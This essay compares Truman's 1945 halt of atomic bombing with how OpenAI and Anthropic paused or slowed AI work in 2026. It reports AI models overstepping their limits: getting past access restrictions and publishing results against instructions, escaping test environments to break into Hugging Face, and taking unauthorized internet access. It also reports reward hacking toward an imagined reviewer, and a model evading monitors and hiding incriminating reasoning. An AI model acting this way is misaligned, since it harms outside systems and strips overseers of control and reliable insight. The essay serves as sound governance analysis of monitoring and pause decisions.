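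Refusing had also become much easier. In July it would have meant shelving a two-billion-dollar weapon that nobody had used, in a war with no clear end. By 10 August the bomb had destroyed two cities, so nobody could call the project a waste. Japan had just offered to surrender on one condition, so Truman would lose only a few days by refusing a third attack.

Truman probably halted the atomic attacks mainly because he gave up little by doing so. On 14 August, with no final answer from Japan, he told a British diplomat that he had no alternative to a third bomb. He knew by then what it would do, so that knowledge alone did not rule out another attack. His halt was closer to a suspension while he waited for Tokyo than to a rejection of the weapon. Even so, a third attack would have needed his order, unlike the second.

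Truman kept this control after the war. Ross, drawing on Wellerstein's book, recounts that the armed forces wanted custody of the bombs and that Truman resisted as far as politics allowed. During the Korean War he handed over a small number, partly to show support for the military while he dismissed its most popular general, Douglas MacArthur, but he kept the sole authority to order their use. Wellerstein argues that this helped prevent another atomic attack during Truman's presidency and establish a norm against one. The rule required a president to decide on any use of the bomb, but it did not limit what the country built, and Truman authorised the hydrogen bomb.

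### OpenAI suspends a long-running model

OpenAI's first stop of 2026 involved an internal model that can work on its own for very long periods. In May, the company announced that the model had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a limited group of staff was using the model under monitoring when it began to misbehave in ways that the company's tests had not captured. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a security restriction, but this one often kept trying until it found a way round.

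In one case the model was competing in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to report its results only on an internal channel, but it got past the restrictions on outside access and posted them on a public site. OpenAI quickly took the entry down, but other contestants had already seen the method, so withdrawing the model could not stop it from spreading. Several later record entries used the method, including one by a model from Anthropic.

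The company cut off access and made four changes:

- new tests based on the failures it had seen
- training that helps the model to remember its instructions over a long task
- a monitor that follows the whole course of a task, since each step can look harmless by itself, and can pause the work
- better ways for users to inspect what the model has done.

OpenAI then replayed some of the earlier tasks with the monitor on. The monitor caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be low severity. OpenAI described all this on 20 July, several weeks after limited access had resumed.

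Three of the four conditions seem to be met. OpenAI controlled the model, could stop while few people were using it, and learned the facts because it had limited and monitored the model's use. It is harder to tell whether anyone considered a real alternative to repairing the model and bringing it back, such as retiring it. OpenAI describes the episode as proof that its method of gradual deployment works. That is partly fair, because the method did reveal the problem, but it did so by testing the model on the staff who used it.

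The repairs made ordinary use of OpenAI's models safer but did not extend to tests, where the models were freer to do harm. One day later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. It had deliberately left the deployment safeguards off because the test was meant to measure the models' full capabilities.

The company had also had warnings. Its technical report of 26 August acknowledged several signs, some of them weeks old, that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). If those signs never reached the people who could have stopped the tests, those people lacked facts that the organisation held, much as Truman did in July 1945. If the signs did reach them, they made a poor decision to continue.

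### Had OpenAI crossed its own red line?

The break-in raised the question of whether OpenAI's rules already required it to stop. Under its Preparedness Framework, when a model reaches Critical, a level above High, the company is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

A model counts as Critical for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also counts if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, from start to finish, given only a general goal.

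Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, reported that within days several critics argued that the models in the July incident met this definition. Nathan Calvin of Encode said it looked "awfully like" the unreleased model had met it, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnson, the founder of the Midas Project, thought that the model had met it on a plain reading. But he pointed out a gap in the wording, since nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the flaws the models had used included the most severe kinds.

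That gap helps OpenAI only with the first test, because the second does not include severity. On the second, OpenAI could have argued that Hugging Face was not a well-defended target, or that a model told to carry out attacks in an evaluation has more than a general goal. The latter argument is weak, since nobody had told the models to attack another company. OpenAI made neither argument. It did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold, and said that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish what it learned. On 1 September it called Astra the first model it was designating as Critical, so it had not given the July models that designation.

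Johnson also returned to the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI had argued that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The models in the July incident reportedly worked independently for days, so OpenAI could not use that argument for them.

In practice OpenAI did stop a good deal. It deactivated the unreleased prototype that had taken part, encrypted it and barred its researchers from using it. It also stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, and then cleared each kind of work separately. OpenAI did this without conceding that the models were Critical, so it remained free to decide how much to stop and for how long. A rule that binds a company only after it has applied the label itself is a weak constraint. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, rightly said that if this case did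 not cross the threshold, OpenAI needed to say much more about how the threshold worked.

### The Astra slowdown

OpenAI acted more quickly on its next model, Astra, which had no part in the July break-in. After several days of tests, the company concluded on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical capability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It had also voluntarily told the government that it would delay the release, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

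"Cannot rule out" is a low but sensible threshold for action. OpenAI acted before its tests had settled the question and before Astra had attacked anyone, but it paused only the internal work on Astra that fell short of its new security requirements. Whether this counts as the halt that the framework requires depends on how one reads the rule. The rule requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, so a company that writes its new requirements quickly can resume quickly, at least for work that already meets them.

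OpenAI wrote on 18 August that the slowdown had nevertheless brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Astra work was then still waiting for secure computing environments, and the company was moving its safety research into them first. Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, thought the market would probably have reacted strongly to the news if OpenAI had already been listed.

By 1 September, further tests had removed the doubt about whether Astra was Critical. In one expert-led test, it found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI classed it as Critical and released it two days later as GPT-6 Astra. The company had stopped work in August when it only suspected that Astra was Critical, and it says it built the safeguards in between.

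Some of these changes affected OpenAI's own staff. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an Astra model must now pass alignment tests before staff can use it for coding, and then goes through a period of restricted use. The company monitors every use in which the model can operate tools. Other changes affected customers:

- The standard version refuses advanced cybersecurity work, including building an attack to prove that a flaw is real, as eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* explains.
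- A small group of testers got the advanced abilities first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to other defenders later.
- An automatic monitor can stop a task if the model seems to be acting without permission.

In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests that used tricks to get past its training, while the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 per cent. In a simulation based on the July incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of runs and Astra never did.

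OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of Astra, acknowledges that the model is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning, which the monitors read, and includes less incriminating material in it. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could sometimes carry out sabotage without setting off the monitors. OpenAI responds that the testers had asked for evasion, and that Astra breaks safety rules less often overall. Six days after the release, the company added a caution to the system card that the absence of failures in its tests does not prove the model reliable elsewhere. OpenAI therefore released a more dangerous model while one of its main safeguards was getting weaker, and relied on better training to compensate.

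Judged by the four conditions, the release still looks like a decision. OpenAI could have waited longer, as it did with a larger training run for future versions of Astra. It published the evidence for and against its choice, so the people who approved the release presumably knew both. It also had time, since customers did not yet have the model. The delay lasted less than four weeks from the first announcement, and OpenAI had an earlier model to sell in the meantime. It is less certain what the company would have done if the safeguards had needed a year.

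### Anthropic's refusal and its own pauses

A week after OpenAI slowed Astra, Anthropic argued in its August risk report that its most capable models would not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards described there. It had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment but was not slowing development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It had no plans to release the stronger model, but staff were already using it heavily. Anthropic described Model 2 as one of many experimental versions that it trains without intending to sell, so holding it back was not a safety pause.

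This fitted the company's reasoning in February, when Jared Kaplan said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Fortune, June 2026).

On 31 August Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had found three incidents in which its models entered real computer systems during tests, and that the UK AI Security Institute had reported another. Anthropic then suspended the riskier training environments (sets of tasks and rewards from which a model learns) for its unreleased models. It also suspended cybersecurity tests by outside partners and, briefly, its own. The pause in those training environments lasted several weeks, so it was almost certainly in force when the company published its argument that it did not need to pause.

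The two positions are barely compatible. Anthropic had said that its safeguards made a general pause unnecessary, and it had paused only the parts of its training where they had failed. It told Axios that it wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). But a reader of the August report could not have known that the company was already stopping parts of its training for safety reasons.

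Anthropic used the time to build a detector that blocks a model's action when it tries to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It also wrote rules for outside testers. One is that testers should first check that a task can be solved, because models given an impossible task tend to look for forbidden ways to finish it.

The same post revealed two earlier stops that no public incident had prompted. In February Anthropic noticed that its model Mythos Preview was learning to please an imagined reviewer instead of doing its tasks properly. The company threw away three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month because staff were producing environments faster than anyone could check them. During the freeze it found problems in more than a tenth of the environments in use. These stops caused little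 disruption because Anthropic caught the problems early.

The weak point of Anthropic's refusal is how well it knew its own models. In a later assessment of the incidents, it wrote that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Mowshowitz makes a related complaint about a test in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times. Anthropic noticed only when OpenAI's disclosure led it to search its old records, and he asks how the company can be confident that it would notice something worse.

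Anthropic's refusal to adopt a general pause was still a decision by the four conditions. It had the power and the time, and it considered a pause and published its reasons for rejecting one. By mid-August it knew about the incidents, though it had not finished investigating them. Nobody in the company yet knew how far the misalignment went, though such ordinary uncertainty does not prevent a decision. But uncertainty about whether the safeguards work is a poor reason to rely on them. OpenAI treated a danger it could not rule out as grounds for slowing down, and Anthropic's general conclusion would have been more convincing if it had done the same.

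### How long the pauses lasted and who ordered them

| What stopped | How long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running internal model | Not published | Limited access returned under monitoring |
| OpenAI's prototype from the July incident | No end announced | Deactivated and closed to researchers |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Continued on a smaller scale under stricter controls |
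| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August, start not published | Restarted under new requirements |
| Anthropic's riskier training environments | Several weeks | Mostly running again by 31 August |
| Anthropic's own cybersecurity tests | "Briefly" | Running again by 31 August |
| Cybersecurity tests of Anthropic's unreleased models by outside partners | Not published | Running again by 31 August under new rules |

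Only one stop in the table has no announced end, and it concerns a prototype that OpenAI never intended to sell.

Neither company has named the person who ordered any of these pauses, and their posts use "we". Altman, who has the final say at OpenAI unless he delegates it, defended the August pause on X by writing that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outstripped safety. OpenAI also said it was regularly briefing its board's Safety and Security Committee on the controls it had imposed after the July incident. But outsiders do not know who proposed a pause, who objected or what else the executives considered. For 10 August 1945, historians have Marshall's note and Wallace's diary, neither of which was written for the public. The companies wrote their accounts for publication at a time when, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*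 (Nolan, 2026), both were preparing to sell shares.

OpenAI has given some staff the power to pause work without asking the chief executive. If its monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The officers on Tinian could also act without asking Washington, but their authority was to continue the bombing. OpenAI's arrangement depends on how the teams treat an alarm that might be false. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed real faults in training environments as false positives and left the environments in use too long.

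Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, called the pauses a good first step but told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". Truman's halt was equally ad hoc when he ordered it, but it lasted because he kept the new rule that no bomb could be used without a president's order. OpenAI's requirement that an Astra model pass alignment tests before staff use it widely is the nearest equivalent so far, because both rules make restraint the default.

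## How far the comparison with AI holds

Writers have compared AI with at least fifty things, from electricity to contact with extraterrestrials, but the comparison with nuclear weapons has prevailed, according to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026). In February 2025 the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Most people who draw the parallel want guidance on arms races, treaties or inspection. Few ask whether momentum could lead to the use of an AI model as it led to the bombing of Hiroshima. Some of the differences between AI and nuclear weapons that matter most for a treaty hardly affect that question.

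### What researchers have drawn from the bomb

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to advise on AI. They cover the early development of a new technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, concluded that the comparison can be useful even though the two technologies differ a great deal. Writers borrow nuclear vocabulary for rivalry between states and learn from policies that failed. For example, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. One of the works infers from this that a country behind in AI would reject a similar offer.

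Hatz included only works that drew recommendations from nuclear history, so these works were likely to make the comparison look useful. By her description, only a few study the years before the first nuclear test.

In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord tells readers to treat the history as "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land", and not as a map. He draws a lesson about secrecy from Soviet spies, who obtained key ideas from Los Alamos and Britain within about two months to two years. An AI company that postpones its safety research until just before a breakthrough would likewise have little time before rivals caught up. Ord also thinks Vannevar Bush made a large mistake in 1941 when he told the atomic scientists not to consider, discuss or suggest policy, since they were doing much of the best thinking on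 the subject. He would have commissioned written advice from them, with no obligation to follow it.

Critics think the differences outweigh the similarities. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two. They would rather have governments agree on how to behave than try to restrict access to the technology. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) came out of a meeting of more than sixty specialists, partly funded by the Future of Life Institute. Participants found the analogy "informative and incomplete". Several objected to how often the US government invokes the Manhattan Project, because the government is not building frontier AI and cannot manage it by secrecy or direct control.

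### One government and several companies

In 1945 one order from Truman could have stopped any American use of the atomic bomb, which no other country had. The chief executive of an AI company can stop the release of only that company's models. Even the US government, which suspended Anthropic's Fable 5, has no such power over Chinese developers.

Ord describes how, when several parties can each act alone and judge the danger differently, the most optimistic one goes ahead even if most of the others think it unwise. Atomic scientists faced this problem in March 1939, when Szilard, Teller and Fermi met in New York to discuss whether to publish their evidence that a chain reaction was possible. Fermi wanted to publish, but Szilard and Teller outvoted him and he accepted the result. A French group under Frédéric Joliot-Curie published its own findings that March and April anyway, so the information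 became public without a joint decision to release it.

Money adds to the pressure. By Ord's figures, the whole American bomb programme cost about as much as nine days of the war. The historian Adam Tooze thinks money is the main reason AI is not a new Manhattan Project. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), he repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the project would not have crashed the stock market, whereas stopping the AI boom might. That is a strong argument about halting investment in AI, but it applies less to holding back one model for a month, as OpenAI did with Astra while it had an older model to sell.

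Companies also lack the excuse that a war is killing people every day. Customers and investors can push a company towards caution. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that they will if companies have to disclose their risks.

Gibbons likens the heads of AI companies to American presidents, who can order a nuclear attack alone. That arrangement grew out of Truman's halt to atomic bombing on 10 August. It makes drift less likely because nothing happens until one person gives an order, though that person may still give a terrible order. Drift is therefore somewhat less likely for a single company's release than it was for the bomb, but more likely for the industry as a whole, which nobody has the power to stop.

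### Two bombs and many releases

The United States used two atomic bombs within three days, which left almost no time to learn from the first. An AI company learns something from every release and can usually act on it. OpenAI, for example, withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users after three days, although millions of people had already used it.

The exception is a model whose weights anyone can download, because the company cannot recall it. Klyman and Piliero add that users can cheaply remove its safeguards with a little more training. Publishing weights therefore resembles dropping a bomb more than selling access does, since the company loses its chance to stop as soon as it publishes.

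Frequent releases also have the disadvantage of becoming routine. The staff of a company that releases a model every few weeks will probably ask whether the latest version is ready more often than whether to keep making new ones. The "incremental decisions" that Michael Sherry describes in the bombing of Japan had a similar effect. Each raid differed only a little from the last, and none looked like the moment to decide whether to burn cities.

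In a background paper for the Federation of American Scientists, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment suggests that AI may never have a "Hiroshima moment". Its effects may instead spread slowly, as those of electricity did, while companies and armies put it to use. If he is right, executives and governments may never get a shock like the photograph that Stimson showed Truman. When a company can withdraw a model, a bad release is easier to correct and drift in any single case does less damage, but a long series of small releases makes drift more likely.

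### Intended and unintended harm

The bomb's planners wanted to destroy a city. Franck's group could ask Groves to give up that aim, but could not offer him a safer way of achieving it. AI companies do not want their models to break into other firms or help terrorists, so executives have reason to listen when an employee warns that a model might do so, and the company can often fix the fault and release the model later. This makes drift less likely where the danger is sudden and easy to trace to one model.

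When the harm is uncertain, by contrast, drift is more likely than it was in 1945. Nobody then had to prove that an atomic bomb would kill people, but someone who objects to an AI model first has to show that it will do harm, often with tests that the company designed. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, likens the danger less to a nuclear explosion than to nuclear winter, the uncertain chain of failed harvests and other disasters that might follow a nuclear war. Nobody would choose such an outcome, and no single release need cause it, so each company could contribute to it without deciding to.

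How people act under uncertainty depends on what they think caution means. Ord recounts that in 1939 Fermi and Szilard both wanted to be conservative about the chain reaction. To Fermi this meant playing down the possibility, while to Szilard it meant assuming it would happen and taking precautions. Ord noticed the same confusion between AI researchers and safety specialists at a conference in 2015. OpenAI followed Szilard's meaning when it slowed Astra because it could not rule out a critical danger. A company that waits for proof of danger follows Fermi's, and it can continue for a long time without anyone having to make a decision.

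### Secrecy and the press

Secrecy kept the bomb out of the discussion of Japan's surrender terms in May 1945. Zaidi and Dafoe, two AI governance researchers whose work Hatz reviews, argue that secrecy can severely damage an organisation's ability to think through a question.

AI companies guard their technical secrets, but their staff talk to reporters. Axios reported the staff debate of November 2026 while it was still going on, and the objections to OpenAI's adult mode became news within weeks. An executive who ignores a serious warning today should expect the press to report it. Of the four differences, this one most clearly reduces the chance of drift, because outsiders can ask, while there is still time to stop, whether anyone has considered stopping.

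Publicity works less well for models that only the company's own staff use. CNAS wants to require companies to tell the government about certain severe risks from internal use, which the public might otherwise never hear of. Publicity may also lead executives who expect leaks to discuss their doubts in small groups and keep no minutes, and then neither the press nor later historians could tell what they considered.

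### A famous case with a known ending

People study the atomic bomb because it worked and killed a great many people. Anyone who looks only at a project that ended this way will find momentum in it, since every step led to the result. Projects that lost momentum get less attention.

Ord calls the wartime race something of a natural experiment, because Germany, Japan, the Soviet Union and Britain also worked on the bomb. Germany's programme lost its priority, and the Soviet one shrank after the German invasion in 1941. The American programme was nearly stagnant until late 1942, and it spent more than a hundred times as much in its last three years as in the three before. Most of these cases contradict the theory that such projects cannot be stopped. They better fit a narrower theory, that such projects become hard to stop once a government has committed money and people on a large scale. Even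 this theory needs care, because the other programmes were slowed mostly by cost, war and technical failure, and hardly ever by an objection like Szilard's.

Poison gas, which Franck's group had mentioned, is also a useful comparison. The United States had it ready in the same war and under the same leaders but did not use it, so having a weapon did not by itself lead leaders to use it.

Reading history backwards is a related mistake. If Japan had surrendered on 5 August, the target lists and the order of 25 July would still be in the archives, but historians would probably call them contingency plans. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) used Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* to ask why the scientists kept building something so dangerous. He concluded that if superintelligent AI is possible, people are extremely likely to build it, for some of the same reasons.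 His question guaranteed that kind of answer because it covered only people who carried on with a project that succeeded. Other readers of the same history draw different lessons, and one case cannot settle which is right. *reflections on making the atomic bomb*, a 2023 post, concludes that a pause would make little difference in the long run, while Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) argues that scientists have considerable influence.

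Mistakes in the history can also change the lesson. Ord, who relies heavily on Rhodes, writes that Szilard's petition failed to reach Truman because it went through Byrnes, who opposed it. Byrnes had rejected Szilard's earlier memorandum, but the War Department filed away the petition. In Ord's version a powerful opponent blocked the objection, while the documents show that it could fail to reach Truman without anyone opposing it.

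Ord also says that the Allies demanded unconditional surrender only because Roosevelt blurted out the phrase at a press conference in January 1943 and was too proud to take it back. This is probably wrong, though the story appeals to people looking for drift. Roosevelt did later say that the words had just popped into his mind, but four days before the press conference Churchill had cabled his cabinet to propose a public demand for "unconditional surrender", adding that the president liked the idea.

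### GPT-2 and the warnings nobody counts

OpenAI issued the best-known AI warning that many people thought exaggerated. In February 2019 the company, then a small research laboratory with no product, announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible prose. It published only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Some researchers welcomed the caution. Others accused the company of seeking publicity or complained that they could not check its results.

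OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. That August, two recent Brown University graduates published their own copy of the full model, built with about $50,000 worth of computing. In November, OpenAI released the original and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

With hindsight, the warning was too strong for GPT-2. Ord distinguishes between judging people by what they knew at the time and by how things turned out, and by the first standard OpenAI did reasonably well. Nobody had released a model that wrote so fluently, and waiting nine months did the company very little harm. OpenAI considered full release, chose a slower one and could have chosen otherwise, so this was a decision. But its restraint protected the public for only about six months, until someone else published an equivalent model.

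Companies have since used staged release for models with better evidence of danger. According to Foreign Policy, Anthropic first gave its Mythos model to a group including Apple, Google and Microsoft so that they could fix flaws in their own systems. Britain's AI Security Institute had found that Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's simulated takeover of an entire network.

The Manhattan Project had a mistaken warning too. In the summer of 1942 Teller noticed that an atomic explosion would be hotter than anything before it on Earth, and might set off a reaction in the air or the sea that would burn the whole planet. Some colleagues did not take this seriously, but Oppenheimer reported it to Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to run such a risk. Further calculations convinced Teller and the others that the reaction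 could not happen. Ord credits the physicists for checking but wishes that someone outside the project had reviewed the work. In 1954 the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test exploded with three times the expected force because Los Alamos scientists had wrongly assumed that one ingredient would not contribute.

A fair judgement of how organisations treat warnings would need a count of all of them, including those that managers accepted and those that proved wrong. As far as Hatz's descriptions show, none of the 43 works contains such a count. The existing record is lopsided. If a manager accepts an objection over lunch and changes the plan, journalists have no story to report. Overruled warnings become famous if disaster follows, and people forget most of the others. The public AI cases, such as the testers' doubts about GPT-4o, have the same bias.

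### Momentum or disagreement

An organisation that rejects most objections may be unable to stop, or it may have weighed them and found most of them weak. Even a full count of objections and rejections could not distinguish these cases, so the evidence has to come from how people handled each objection.

| Evidence | Suggests reasoned disagreement | Suggests momentum |
|---|---|---|
| The reply | It answers the objection that people made | It answers a different objection, or nobody replies |
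| New facts | Leaders reopen the question | The conclusion stays the same while the reasons change |
| Timing | Leaders reply while they can still stop | The objection reaches them after the plan is settled |
| The objectors | They can explain why they lost | They do not know who considered their case |

The project handled Teller's worry about the atmosphere in the ways listed under reasoned disagreement. People with authority heard it, physicists tested the exact claim, and Teller changed his mind. The Franck Report did not get this treatment. The Scientific Panel answered a different argument, the Trinity test did not lead anyone to reopen the question, and the scientists in Chicago never got a reaction.

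This contrast could also arise without momentum, because leaders may handle technical objections better than political ones in any project. Calculation could settle Teller's question, but no experiment could show how Stalin would react to a demonstration. It would be fairer to compare two political objections, and Stimson's objection to bombing Kyoto was one. His case was moral and diplomatic, and it succeeded because he had the power to insist. That suggests the objector's rank mattered more than the quality of the argument, which fits momentum better than reasoned disagreement.

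At AI companies, the most useful evidence would be a dated record of each serious objection, the reply, who made the decision and what that person said would change their mind. After a year, an outside reviewer could also check how many of the staff warnings that SB 53 obliges large developers to collect had led to a change, and how many had proved right. Ord suggests a "red team" to make the strongest case for not proceeding, and a separate group of scientists to check the calculations independently. If executives answered the red team's case before each large training run, their answers would show whether they had considered stopping. If they gave the same answer year after year while the models and the risks changed, that would be evidence of momentum, even if someone had approved each release.
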